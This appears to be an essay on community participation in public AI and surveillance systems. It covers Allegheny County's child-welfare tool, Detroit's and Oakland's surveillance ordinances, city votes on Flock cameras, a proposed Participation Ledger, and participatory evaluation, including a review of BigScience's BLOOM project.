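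| Oakland | Public control over police surveillance | A commission's advice, council decisions and annual reports | The council must consider the commission's advice before approving new technology |

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families when someone calls its hotline to report suspected child maltreatment. The county's own evaluation lists the people it consulted, including caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found that none of the documents listed an affected family as a participant. Presenters at the meetings explained that the tool used only data "already collected and owned by the County", which addressed privacy but not whether the county should score families at all.

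Research with affected families, published separately in 2019, recorded their objection that the tool treated poverty as a fault in the parents. An ethical review that the county published in 2017 had argued that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure", but it did not address whether signs of poverty should count as risk. The official documents don't show whether the county considered the families' objection. However, Vaithianathan, one of the researchers who recorded it, was first author of the county's 2017 report on developing the tool, so at least one of the developers knew about the objection by 2019. The county's later silence may therefore reflect a decision not to answer it.

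Caseworkers had more influence than families because they did not have to follow the tool's advice. A 2022 study that Pandey and Saxena cite found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often cases were selected for investigation. The workers' judgements reduced the disparity to 9%.

Detroit police signed a contract in 2017, without public input or the city council's approval, that added facial recognition to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. The council extended the contract, and Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available". Pandey and Saxena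 argue that the council treated Petty's objection to racial surveillance as one preference to weigh against another. But their source for the meeting is a local radio report, which may leave out much of what the councilmembers said.

The campaign helped produce a 2021 ordinance that requires a public report, hearings and a council vote before the city buys surveillance technology. Petty criticised the ordinance's exception for "exigent circumstances", which she said the police would define for themselves.

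Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre linked to the city's port. A later ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation and decide that a technology's benefits outweigh its costs before approving it. Pandey and Saxena call Oakland a partial exception. They credit the power to refuse a technology, which the law established before any particular consultation, and the oversight body outside the police department. The city also had to justify each purchase and report on its use every year. But a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents the commission had requested, and the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them.

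### The argument about records

Pandey and Saxena call their explanation the "legibility trap". Public institutions have to account for their decisions through records, so they act on what those records can hold. They choose the record categories before consulting anyone, and the demands that would limit them most, such as not using a system at all, don't fit. Communities therefore need some authority the institution doesn't control, because better records alone can't give them power.

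Suppose a city's feedback form has boxes for accuracy, privacy and cost. A resident writes, "Don't buy this system," and a clerk files the comment under privacy. The city then improves its privacy rules, reports that it has responded to public concerns, and buys the system.

Allegheny's records fit this account well, but Detroit's fit it less clearly. Pandey and Saxena themselves list, among the things Detroit documented, opposition to renewing the contract and so continuing to use facial recognition. The council heard the demand to stop and rejected it. On Oakland's city website, public comments about police cameras also include plain refusals, such as "Please vote NO". Records can evidently include refusals, at least when an agency lets people write in their own words.

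The conclusion is easier to defend than the explanation, because the institution can still say no even when the record is perfect. In Oakland in 2025, for example, police proposed a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras read vehicles' number plates. Local News Matters reports that the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October, and that the council approved it 7–1 in December after hearing from 145 people on both sides. Councillors added limits on sharing data with other states and required five independent audits in two years. The commission could influence the debate, but the council held the power that Pandey and Saxena call "a binding no".

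The ordinance requires annual reports, so residents could still learn that police had collected more than half a billion number-plate records in 2025. They had more trouble finding out about the contract. According to an interview in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the city still hadn't signed it in August 2026, and the local journalist interviewed didn't know why.

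### When refusal succeeds

Other cities have voted on the same company's cameras, with different results.

| City | Council vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Richmond, California, March 2026 | 4–3 | Kept the contract until the end of the year and sought limits on data sharing |
| Albany, Oregon, May 2026 | 4–2 | Ended use of the cameras |
| Costa Mesa, California, July 2026 | 6–1 | Kept the cameras but planned to renegotiate the terms |
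| San Diego, California, November 2026 | 7–0 | Broke with Flock |

Albany's council rejected its Public Safety Commission's advice to turn the city's Flock cameras back on. KLCC's *Albany City Council decides against reactivating Flock camera* (2026) reports that dozens of residents attended, many with "Block Flock" signs. A crowd also supported removal in San Diego, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a local newspaper article that the advocacy group reposted. But Costa Mesa's council kept its cameras even though dozens of people spoke against them and only one comment supported them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa will keep Flock Safety cameras, renegoiate terms of city’s contract* (2026).

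Pandey and Saxena could reasonably reply that elections gave residents of Albany and San Diego power outside the consultation, but residents of Detroit and Costa Mesa can vote too. The argument about records therefore doesn't explain why refusal succeeds in some cities and fails in others. Local politics, the price of the contract and the company's reputation may explain more.

Pandey and Saxena say their theory would be proved wrong if a community used a well-designed co-design method to gain genuine accountability over a public AI system already in use, without outside legal authority. Albany doesn't meet this test because residents didn't help design the system and the city has stopped using it. But the test is too narrow, because it excludes successful refusals and the theory is about how institutions screen refusals out.

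The study has other limits. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases because they differed in useful ways, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. Public documents may also fail to show participants' influence, for instance if an objection led officials to drop part of a plan before publishing it. Deciding that a document omits something important takes judgement. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't report how often they disagreed. They argue that years of speaking without an answer can damage people's sense of political agency, and cite Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted". Researchers would need to interview many participants over time to separate that harm from the ordinary tiredness of a long campaign.

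### The Participation Ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of record, the Participation Ledger, a database that would link people's contributions to later changes in an AI system. Each entry records who contributed and in what role, what they consented to, how they were paid, and how others may reuse their contribution. Entries can use pseudonyms to protect privacy.

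Suppose residents test an image generator that a city uses to illustrate plans for a park, and notice that its pictures leave out wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger would work as follows:

1. Staff record the residents' complaint and the request that produced the faulty pictures.
2. Developers record each change they make in response and link it to the complaint.
3. They turn the complaint into a test, perhaps a fixed set of requests and a scoring guide, and run it before and after the change.
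4. They repeat the test on every new version, so that a later update can't bring back the fault unnoticed.

If a new version failed, an authorised community representative could issue a "capability voucher" asking the city to pause the image generator until developers fixed it. Contributors could earn "participation credits" when their test caught a fault, and the city could convert these into payment. The ledger would also show if anyone deleted or rewrote earlier entries.

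Nobody has yet reported using the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani checked that software could validate sample entries, then examined the public documents of four urban AI projects for the information the ledger would require. Three projects clearly described how they recruited participants, but only one gave full terms of payment, and none fully documented the links between contributions and changes. This is good evidence that current records are incomplete, but it can't show that better records would give participants more influence.

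The ledger partly addresses Pandey and Saxena's objection. Independent reviewers could check a city's claim that it had acted on a complaint, and repeated tests would make it harder for the city to quietly abandon a promise. But the design works best for requests to improve a system. The wheelchair complaint leads to a change that can be tested, but a demand not to generate pictures of the park at all produces no change or test if the city rejects it. The resident who made that demand would also be unlikely to earn credits, since these reward contributions that help maintain the system.

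Every change in the ledger must cite the contributions behind it, but the main design doesn't require an answer to every contribution. A small added rule would help by requiring the city to mark each request as accepted, rejected or undecided, give its reasons and name the official responsible. "Do not deploy" would be a standard type of request. Pandey and Saxena likewise recommend that agencies publicly document demands not to deploy a system, so they accept better records but object to relying on records alone.

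Whether the ledger gives participants power depends mainly on the vouchers. A voucher works only within what Mushkani calls an "adoption boundary", the part of the system that the adopting organisation controls. If the city may refuse a request to pause, the voucher is only recorded advice. If a contract or law obliges the city to comply, participants have real authority, but it comes from the contract or law. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger isn't a legal instrument and that organisations might fill in its fields without sharing power.

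### Where participants can get leverage

| Source of leverage | What it lets people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal veto or duty to consult | Block a purchase, or sue if the institution breaks the rules | The veto may belong to officials, and a court may offer no useful remedy |
| Union agreement | Bargain over a system and hold an employer to the terms | It mainly protects the union's members |
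| Community ownership of data | Refuse to supply data, or set conditions on its use | It is weak once a developer has the data or can use other data |
| Procurement conditions | Tie payment or renewal to tests, audits or limits on use | The buyer usually decides whether to enforce them |

A legal duty may achieve little without a clear remedy, as Detroit's experience shows. A 2021 ordinance requires the city to publish a report at least 14 days before any hearing on a proposed surveillance purchase. In 2022, police wanted to extend and expand their use of ShotSpotter, a sensor system that locates gunfire. The city posted the report the day after the council approved the extension, and the council discussed the expansion again six days later. Residents sued. According to BridgeDetroit, a lawyer for the city argued that the council could have approved the purchase even with "complete disregard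 for the ordinance".

In October 2025, nearly three years after the residents sued, the state appeals court ruled in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (Swartzle, 2025) that the city had repeatedly broken the 14-day rule. It allowed the residents to sue because the sensors covered only certain areas, including theirs, and so affected them differently from other people in the city. By that reasoning, residents might find it harder to challenge a system that covered the whole city equally. The court left a lower court to decide the remedy, but said it was "not at all clear" that any remedy existed. On 30 June 2026, the day the $7 million expansion contract was due to expire, the council voted to keep ShotSpotter until the following March for another $2 million. The council first heard hours of testimony from supporters and opponents, according to CBS News' *Detroit City Council OKs $2M ShotSpotter extension*.

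Unions have power that most residents lack, because employers need their members' work. Pandey and Saxena point to UTOPIA, the Scandinavian newspaper project, where workers' participation had influence because unions supported it. Nurses could refuse to use a hospital's software until managers agreed to rules for pausing it. Families in Allegheny had no such option, because the county could score them without their cooperation. Union power has limits, since UTOPIA's agreements did little for the women who typed up journalists' copy.

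Owning data can give people leverage before a developer builds anything. Sloane and colleagues cite Indigenous data sovereignty, under which Indigenous peoples control who can use their data and how. A speakers' association with the only large collection of recordings in its language could refuse to share them unless the developer accepted its conditions. The association would have much less power after training, since withdrawing the recordings wouldn't remove what the model had learned from them. Families in Allegheny couldn't withhold their records because the county already owned them.

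Any institution that buys AI can set procurement conditions, which work best before it signs or renews a contract. Richmond's council told its attorney to negotiate a ban on unauthorised data sharing, according to KTVU's *Richmond votes to extend Flock cameras amid privacy concerns* (2026), and Costa Mesa's council proposed stronger control over who could see its data. A city could go further and make payment depend on tests that residents had chosen. For example, it could withhold $400,000 of a $2 million contract until the system passed.

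However, residents usually aren't parties to the contract, and a city that likes a system may not enforce the terms. An ordinance could require such conditions in every surveillance contract and let any resident sue to enforce them. It could also void any contract approved in breach of the rules, so that residents who won in court would have a remedy.

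## Methods for critical reflection on outcomes

A city's supplier can meet every condition in its contract and still deliver a system the city should never have ordered. Critical reflection therefore goes beyond a performance review, which checks whether a project reached its targets. Evaluators also examine whether those were the right targets, whether the measures captured them, and whether the right people made the decisions.

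The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights, gives an example from health care in *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025). A hospital might introduce AI to improve patients' health, then judge it by the cost of care because cost is easy to track. But costs also fall when patients stop coming or doctors stop ordering screening tests. In those cases, a performance review would record a success, but patients and nurses could explain why it wasn't one.

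Participatory projects also need this kind of reflection. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) observes that participation typically starts after someone has defined the problem and the criteria for success. People who join at that point can help a project reach its targets but have had no chance to dispute them, and a review that checks only those targets still doesn't give them one.

### Sharing control of the evaluation

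In participatory evaluation, participants share control over the questions, the interpretation of the results and what happens next. Mushkani contrasts this with using participants only as a source of data. For example, a hospital would share control of a patient satisfaction survey if patients helped write it, discussed what the answers meant and had a say in the hospital's response, rather than only filling it in.

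A study's result can depend on who chooses what it measures. *Starting a conversation about estimands with public partners involved in clinical trials* describes a group of public partners who unanimously supported involving people like themselves in choosing estimands, the exact quantities that studies set out to estimate. Suppose doctors make serious errors in 8% of their notes, and note-taking software halves that rate, but doctors use it in only half of their consultations. The error rate is 4% where they use the software and 6% overall. The developer would probably rather report the 4%, but the 6% is more relevant to patients' own care because they can't choose whether their doctor turns the software on.

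This method can reveal that a project has been answering the wrong question. It is usually biased by who takes part, because people with the time and patience to help run an evaluation often still believe in the project. Organisers may also exaggerate how much control they shared. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a report on a clinical trial, avoids such exaggeration. It states that three advisers reviewed the materials for patients and a public group helped to interpret the findings, but that none of them had authority over the trial's design, outcomes or analysis. It calls their role consultative.

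### Evaluating while there is time to change course

Participatory action research builds evaluation into the project from the start. *Evaluating Participatory Action Research Projects* (Diaz and Polanco, 2026), a guide for agricultural advisers, draws on Cousins and Whitmore (1998), who described evaluation as part of a continuing cycle of inquiry and action. At intervals, participants revisit the original goals, examine how they are sharing power, discuss unintended effects and revise the plan.

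In one example, organic farmers and advisers in Michigan and Malawi chose their own measures of soil health. They judged the soil's colour and texture by hand, counted earthworms after rain and scored how well crops withstood drought. At quarterly meetings they compared their records and changed their methods. The farmers reported better soil and yields, and became better at judging soil themselves.

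These measures suited the farmers and cost little to repeat. But the people who had adopted the new methods also judged the results, without laboratory tests. Testing soil from a few of the fields would have shown whether higher scores reflected better soil or the farmers' hopes. Diaz and Polanco mention two other common problems: confident speakers can drown out everybody else, and goals may shift so much that early measurements no longer apply.

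A change in goals may reflect learning or hide a failure. A project that failed to produce the higher yields it promised could decide afterwards that its real purpose was to build farmers' confidence. Evaluators can guard against this by comparing outcomes with aims that the project team wrote down and dated beforehand. If the aims change, the team keeps reporting the old measure alongside the new one and records who asked for the change. This comparison is good at exposing a convenient change of purpose, but it favours projects with modest or vague aims. It also misses harms that nobody foresaw, so evaluators still need to ask people open questions about what happened.

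### Interviews after the event

Documents seldom record why people made a decision or how it felt to lose an argument. Interviews can recover some of this. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They warn that interviewees may remember incompletely, let later events affect their memories, or make their project sound better than it was. The researchers also read online sources about the projects as background where they could.

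Such checks are worthwhile because even published histories contain basic errors. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a paper about a later open model, states that Hugging Face began as an initiative of BigScience, but Hugging Face helped to start BigScience.

The choice of interviewees can distort an evaluation's findings more than bad memory does. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a good reputation and interviewed their organisers but none of the participants. They acknowledge both limits. A study like this would leave out somebody who had left a project because nobody listened to her. An evaluator can look for people who left and use the minutes to ask them about particular decisions before asking for their general impressions.

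### The researcher's own position

Some researchers publish a positionality statement, which describes how their background and commitments may affect their work. Cooper and Zafiroglu explain that they support participatory machine learning, have organised participation themselves, and usually take part in projects as researchers rather than participants. They work outside North America and Europe, which encouraged them to look for projects beyond those two regions.

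Their last point is the most useful because it connects their position to a choice they made. A statement that only lists the researcher's nationality and profession leaves readers to guess how these affected the research. Because researchers write these statements about themselves, they are likely to mention only the biases they have noticed and are comfortable admitting. A critic with different commitments who reads the same interviews may find other biases.

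Outside case studies bring in such a critic. Outsiders can compare several projects and check a project's claims against its official records, as Pandey and Saxena did. But they depend on insiders for access and tend to study projects that are well known and well documented. They may also have ties to the projects they study. Linåker and colleagues' study had four authors, one of whom worked for Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects it covers. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared BigScience with two other communities, but two of its five authors had also helped write BigScience's account of itself. Agreement between those two accounts therefore adds little to the evidence.

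### What the public can add to testing

Participants can also help test the system itself. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that public involvement can make evaluations more accurate as well as fairer, and identify five parts of an evaluation it can improve.

| Part | What the public can contribute |
|---|---|
| Equipoise | People who disagree or are uncertain commit to a shared test and agree to accept its result |
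| Measurement | They notice when a measure misses what matters |
| Explanation | They help to explain why a system produces the results it does |
| Inference | They help to correct bias in the data behind a conclusion |
| Interpretation | They explain what a finding means for the people it affects |

The best-documented example comes from Chicago, where for years the police published only their own summaries of complaints against officers. The Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, sued, and in 2020 a judge ordered the police to release the complaints themselves. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, by Megan Price, describes how hundreds of volunteers then read complaints in groups and sorted some into categories. Data scientists trained a model on these categories and used it to sort the rest.

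The volunteers had classified some incidents as sexual assault or rape where the police had summarised them as something more routine, such as an improper search. A model trained on the police summaries would have learned to repeat the mistake. The volunteers also noticed that many people had complained that the police ignored a missing-person report. Two researchers followed this up, and their investigation won a Pulitzer Prize.

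For inference, HRDAG cites its work with the American Civil Liberties Union on Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. The two organisations found that the tool unfairly labelled certain families "high risk", and HRDAG says public involvement helped correct for bias in the evaluation.

Matias and Price address the common worries that public input is subjective, unreliable and hard to organise, and that local findings may not apply elsewhere. A project can check reliability by having two groups classify the same complaints separately. If they agree on 90% of the complaints, the categories are probably clear, and the other 10% are worth reading closely. But agreement can't rule out a bias that both groups share. For example, people who volunteer to read complaints against the police may already distrust the police.

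In the Chicago case, volunteers found serious problems missing from the official summaries, but paid analysts with the same documents might have done just as well. Price also helped choose the cases in her argument, and her organisation worked on some of them. A fairer test would give the same system to two teams with equal budgets, only one of which included affected people. Independent judges who didn't know which team had reported each fault could then count the real ones.

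A public red-teaming event is a quicker way to involve outsiders. The organiser invites people to attack a model and report what goes wrong. A large and varied crowd may try things the developer's staff would not think of. But people who enter such events are usually confident with technology, and they look for whatever earns points or prizes. These events can show that a fault exists but not how often ordinary users meet it. To learn what worries patients, an organiser could pay some to take part and let them set a few of the targets.

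### Street Review

Residents can also decide what a test should measure. In Street Review, a project in Montreal, they helped set the criteria for judging streets, then rated photographs. Mushkani (2026) reports in *The urban right to AI* that in one study 12 people judged 20 streets, shown from 60 viewpoints, for inclusivity, accessibility, appearance and practicality. In another, 28 residents gave interviews, then rated and ranked images, partly in small groups. The ratings helped train a model that scored about 45,000 street images across the city.

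Participants agreed more about some qualities visible in a photograph than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but disagreements remained. Mushkani argues that cities should record such disagreement rather than treat it as an error in the data. A single average would hide it. If half the raters give a street 1 out of 5 for inclusivity and half give it 5, the average is 3.

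A related project, LIVS, spent two years working with 30 community organisations. They supplied 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria for judging images of public spaces. Each criterion covers more than 100 concepts on average, so whoever grouped them had a lot of influence over the result. Participants' choices between pairs of images then helped fine-tune an image generator. In a workshop, residents preferred the fine-tuned model's image in 700 comparisons and the original model's in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

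A developer could truthfully claim that residents preferred the new model 70% of the time when they had a preference, but they preferred it in only a third of all comparisons. Mushkani reports the neutral answers as well and treats them as a reason for more discussion. Outsiders should be more cautious about the citywide map, because a few dozen people can't represent Montreal, and 45,000 scored images may look more authoritative than the ratings behind them.

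### BigScience on its own terms

BigScience, which built the open model BLOOM, is a good project to study with these methods because its members wrote down their aims early and published an unusually frank account afterwards. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) trace the project to conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and people from two French computing organisations, GENCI and IDRIS. They wanted to use Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, to train a large language model outside the big technology companies. In their request for computing time, they named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values.

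Volunteers worked from May 2021 to July 2022. Ten proposed working groups grew to 30, covering subjects from engineering to law. Before acting on a decision, the groups were supposed to resolve the concerns of everyone affected and everyone with relevant expertise. Members wrote an ethical charter together and adopted the final version by questionnaire, so that people with no time for long ethical debates could still respond. *Stronger Together* (2023) also describes working groups set up to scrutinise the project and oversee access to its products. The results included ROOTS, a multilingual collection of training text, and BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

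BigScience did well on openness, despite the restrictions in BLOOM's licence, but its record on inclusion is harder to judge. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions from 365 of them, about 30%, to the published results. They located 308 of these contributors, in 38 countries. The other registrants may have done work that left no trace, or may have only followed the discussion. Community leaders told Ding and colleagues that following the discussion is a common and useful way to get to know a project.

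Only 24 people answered the closing survey, about 2% of those registered, and most of them had a background in computer science. Almost 70% (16 or 17 people) said they would join another such project, and none ruled it out, but those who had lost interest months earlier were probably the least likely to reply. The respondents' complaints are more informative than their praise. They disliked the poor communication between groups, the dominance of English and the difficulty of joining late.

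The timing is awkward for the question of responsibility, because the organised effort ended before outsiders could download the model, whose use the project's charter and licence were meant to guide. The last workshop took place on 27 May 2022 and the model came out in early July, although several groups carried on working.

### Who had influence in BigScience

BigScience formally worked by consensus, but the supercomputer's schedule set deadlines that its members couldn't change. Ideally, they would have decided how to govern the data before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing the text. To be ready in time, they did much of this work in parallel, with what Akiki and colleagues call "more or less success".

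When consensus was too slow, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own staff. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without them. The project was not a legal entity, so it was easy to join but couldn't pay contributors. People whose employers gave them time could therefore do much more than those who worked in the evenings.

Linåker and colleagues describe this concentration of power more bluntly. Between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full-time, only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and Wolf, the company's chief scientific officer, had the final say. The members' own account does not mention that he had the final say. Three of its seven authors, including Wolf, worked for Hugging Face.

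Linåker and colleagues interviewed someone from the open research group EleutherAI who had almost the opposite complaint, that running a research project by committee took too much work and time and produced compromise instead of agreement. Both criticisms can be right. Volunteers may spend months discussing a choice that a company then has to make in a day because the computing time is about to start. Before recruiting anyone, a later project could publish a list of decisions that states whether volunteers or the host will make each one, and by what date.

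### BLOOM since its release

The example BigScience set has lasted better than its model, BLOOM. The project led to at least 16 other papers and to follow-up projects such as BigCode and BigLAM. The team behind Lucie, a French-led open model, credits BigScience with inspiring every open language-model project that followed. That credit is generous, but it shows how well regarded BigScience is.

BLOOM is now old, and most people choosing a model to adapt have little reason to start with it, since newer open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others rival closed ones. The account by the project's members, published five months after BLOOM's release, could assess only how they had worked together. The most important test of the project's aims would be whether BLOOM helped speakers of languages that other models served badly. This would require asking those speakers what they used when BLOOM was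 released and since, and comparing BLOOM with the alternatives available at the time.

### Masakhane's different path

Linåker and colleagues' survey of projects lists 25 datasets and one adapted model, Lugha-Llama, for Masakhane, a grassroots community that works on African languages. Lugha-Llama is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, not BLOOM, even though BigScience, which made BLOOM, had set out to include African languages.

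BigScience needed more than a thousand people to finish one very large model by a deadline, whereas Masakhane has no end date and has to keep going as volunteers change jobs or run out of time. Its representative told Linåker and colleagues that Masakhane had therefore decided to hire a community manager, but wanted to remain a community initiative. The representative also recommended mentoring newcomers and asking contributors how they would like to be paid or credited, so that projects don't simply extract their work.

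Masakhane's approach addresses one of BigScience's main weaknesses, its inability to pay people. But building on Llama creates a dependence on Meta, whose licence requires adapted models to keep the Llama name and users above a certain size to obtain a special licence. African researchers can decide what data to collect and how to adapt the model, but Meta controls the terms for the base model.

The evidence on Masakhane is limited to the account of one representative in 2025, who may have described intentions more than results. Reviewers could learn more by asking former volunteers why they left, checking who was paid, and finding out whether African-language speakers use the datasets and models.

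### A review plan for a small open model

Suppose an association of minority-language speakers and three clinics want to build a small open model that turns consultations into medical notes. They have 60 volunteers and little money. Before recording anything, they could agree on a plan like this.

| Question | Evidence | Who judges | When | Finding that leads to a change or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
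| Do speakers want the model? | Open meetings and a dated list of aims | Association members, by vote | Before recording | A majority is against it: stop |
| Have speakers influenced it? | Every request, with the answer and any change | Review panel | Before release, then yearly | No request has changed anything: pause and renegotiate who decides |
| Is it accurate for each dialect? | Notes checked against recordings | Bilingual clinicians from elsewhere | Before release and each update | One dialect has over twice the serious errors of another: delay and collect more data |
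| Could it expose patients? | Attempts to extract private details, including after fine-tuning | An outside engineer and patients | Before release | It reveals any patient's details: do not publish |
| Does it help? | Errors, correction time and patient interviews, compared with clinics not yet using it | Patients and clinicians | Six months after launch | No improvement: the clinics stop using it |
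| Was the work fair? | Hours, payments and interviews, including with people who left | An interviewer from another project | After a year | Unpaid volunteers do most of the routine work: pay them or reduce it |

The review panel would have five members. Speakers would elect three who had not worked on the model, and the clinics and another community project would each choose one. The developers would supply evidence and could publish a reply, but they couldn't edit the panel's report. If the panel decided to stop the project, the association's rules would require the association to comply.

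The accuracy test shows why the plan needs numbers. Suppose the model makes serious errors in 12 of 100 recordings in one dialect and 5 of 100 in another. Chance could plausibly explain that gap. If the clinicians check 400 recordings in each dialect and find serious errors in 48 and 20, the rates are the same but chance is a very unlikely explanation. The association should therefore plan to check 400 recordings in each dialect, or accept that a smaller test may delay a good model or pass an unfair one.

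Most of the powers to stop the project apply before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If the panel finds a serious fault a year later, the clinics can stop using the model and the association can remove its own copy, warn known users and publish the reason. The plan should include the name of the person who will do this, since the volunteers may have left by then, as many of BigScience's had.

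At the end of the first year, the interviewer might speak to ten active volunteers and ten who left. The interviews would take about a week, and the people who left could explain problems that a survey of active volunteers would miss.

### Does self-review protect reputations?

Critics object that people who review their own project will protect its reputation and their own. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* supports this objection with evidence from psychology, describing a "bias blind spot" in which people judge their own biases more favourably than other people's. For this reason, the paper's review did not involve university officials.

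The BigScience account partly supports the critics. Akiki and colleagues reported how few people answered their survey, the complaints about English and their dependence on Hugging Face, which shows that insiders can be candid. But their admission that BigScience might have failed without Hugging Face also flatters the company, and only a later study reported who had the final say.

Insiders should give evidence, because they know which decisions were disputed and where to find the records, but others should judge the outcomes. Recording the project's aims with dates makes it harder for insiders to redefine success later, and interviewing former members makes it harder to hide disagreements. Outside reviewers also need scrutiny, since they may hope for future work from the project or want to build a reputation by attacking it.

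A small project may not be able to afford professional reviewers. Diaz and Polanco recommend exchanges between projects so that people can learn from one another, and communities could exchange reviews too. Two projects that reviewed each other might both be lenient. With three, the first could review the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so that no project would judge its own reviewer.
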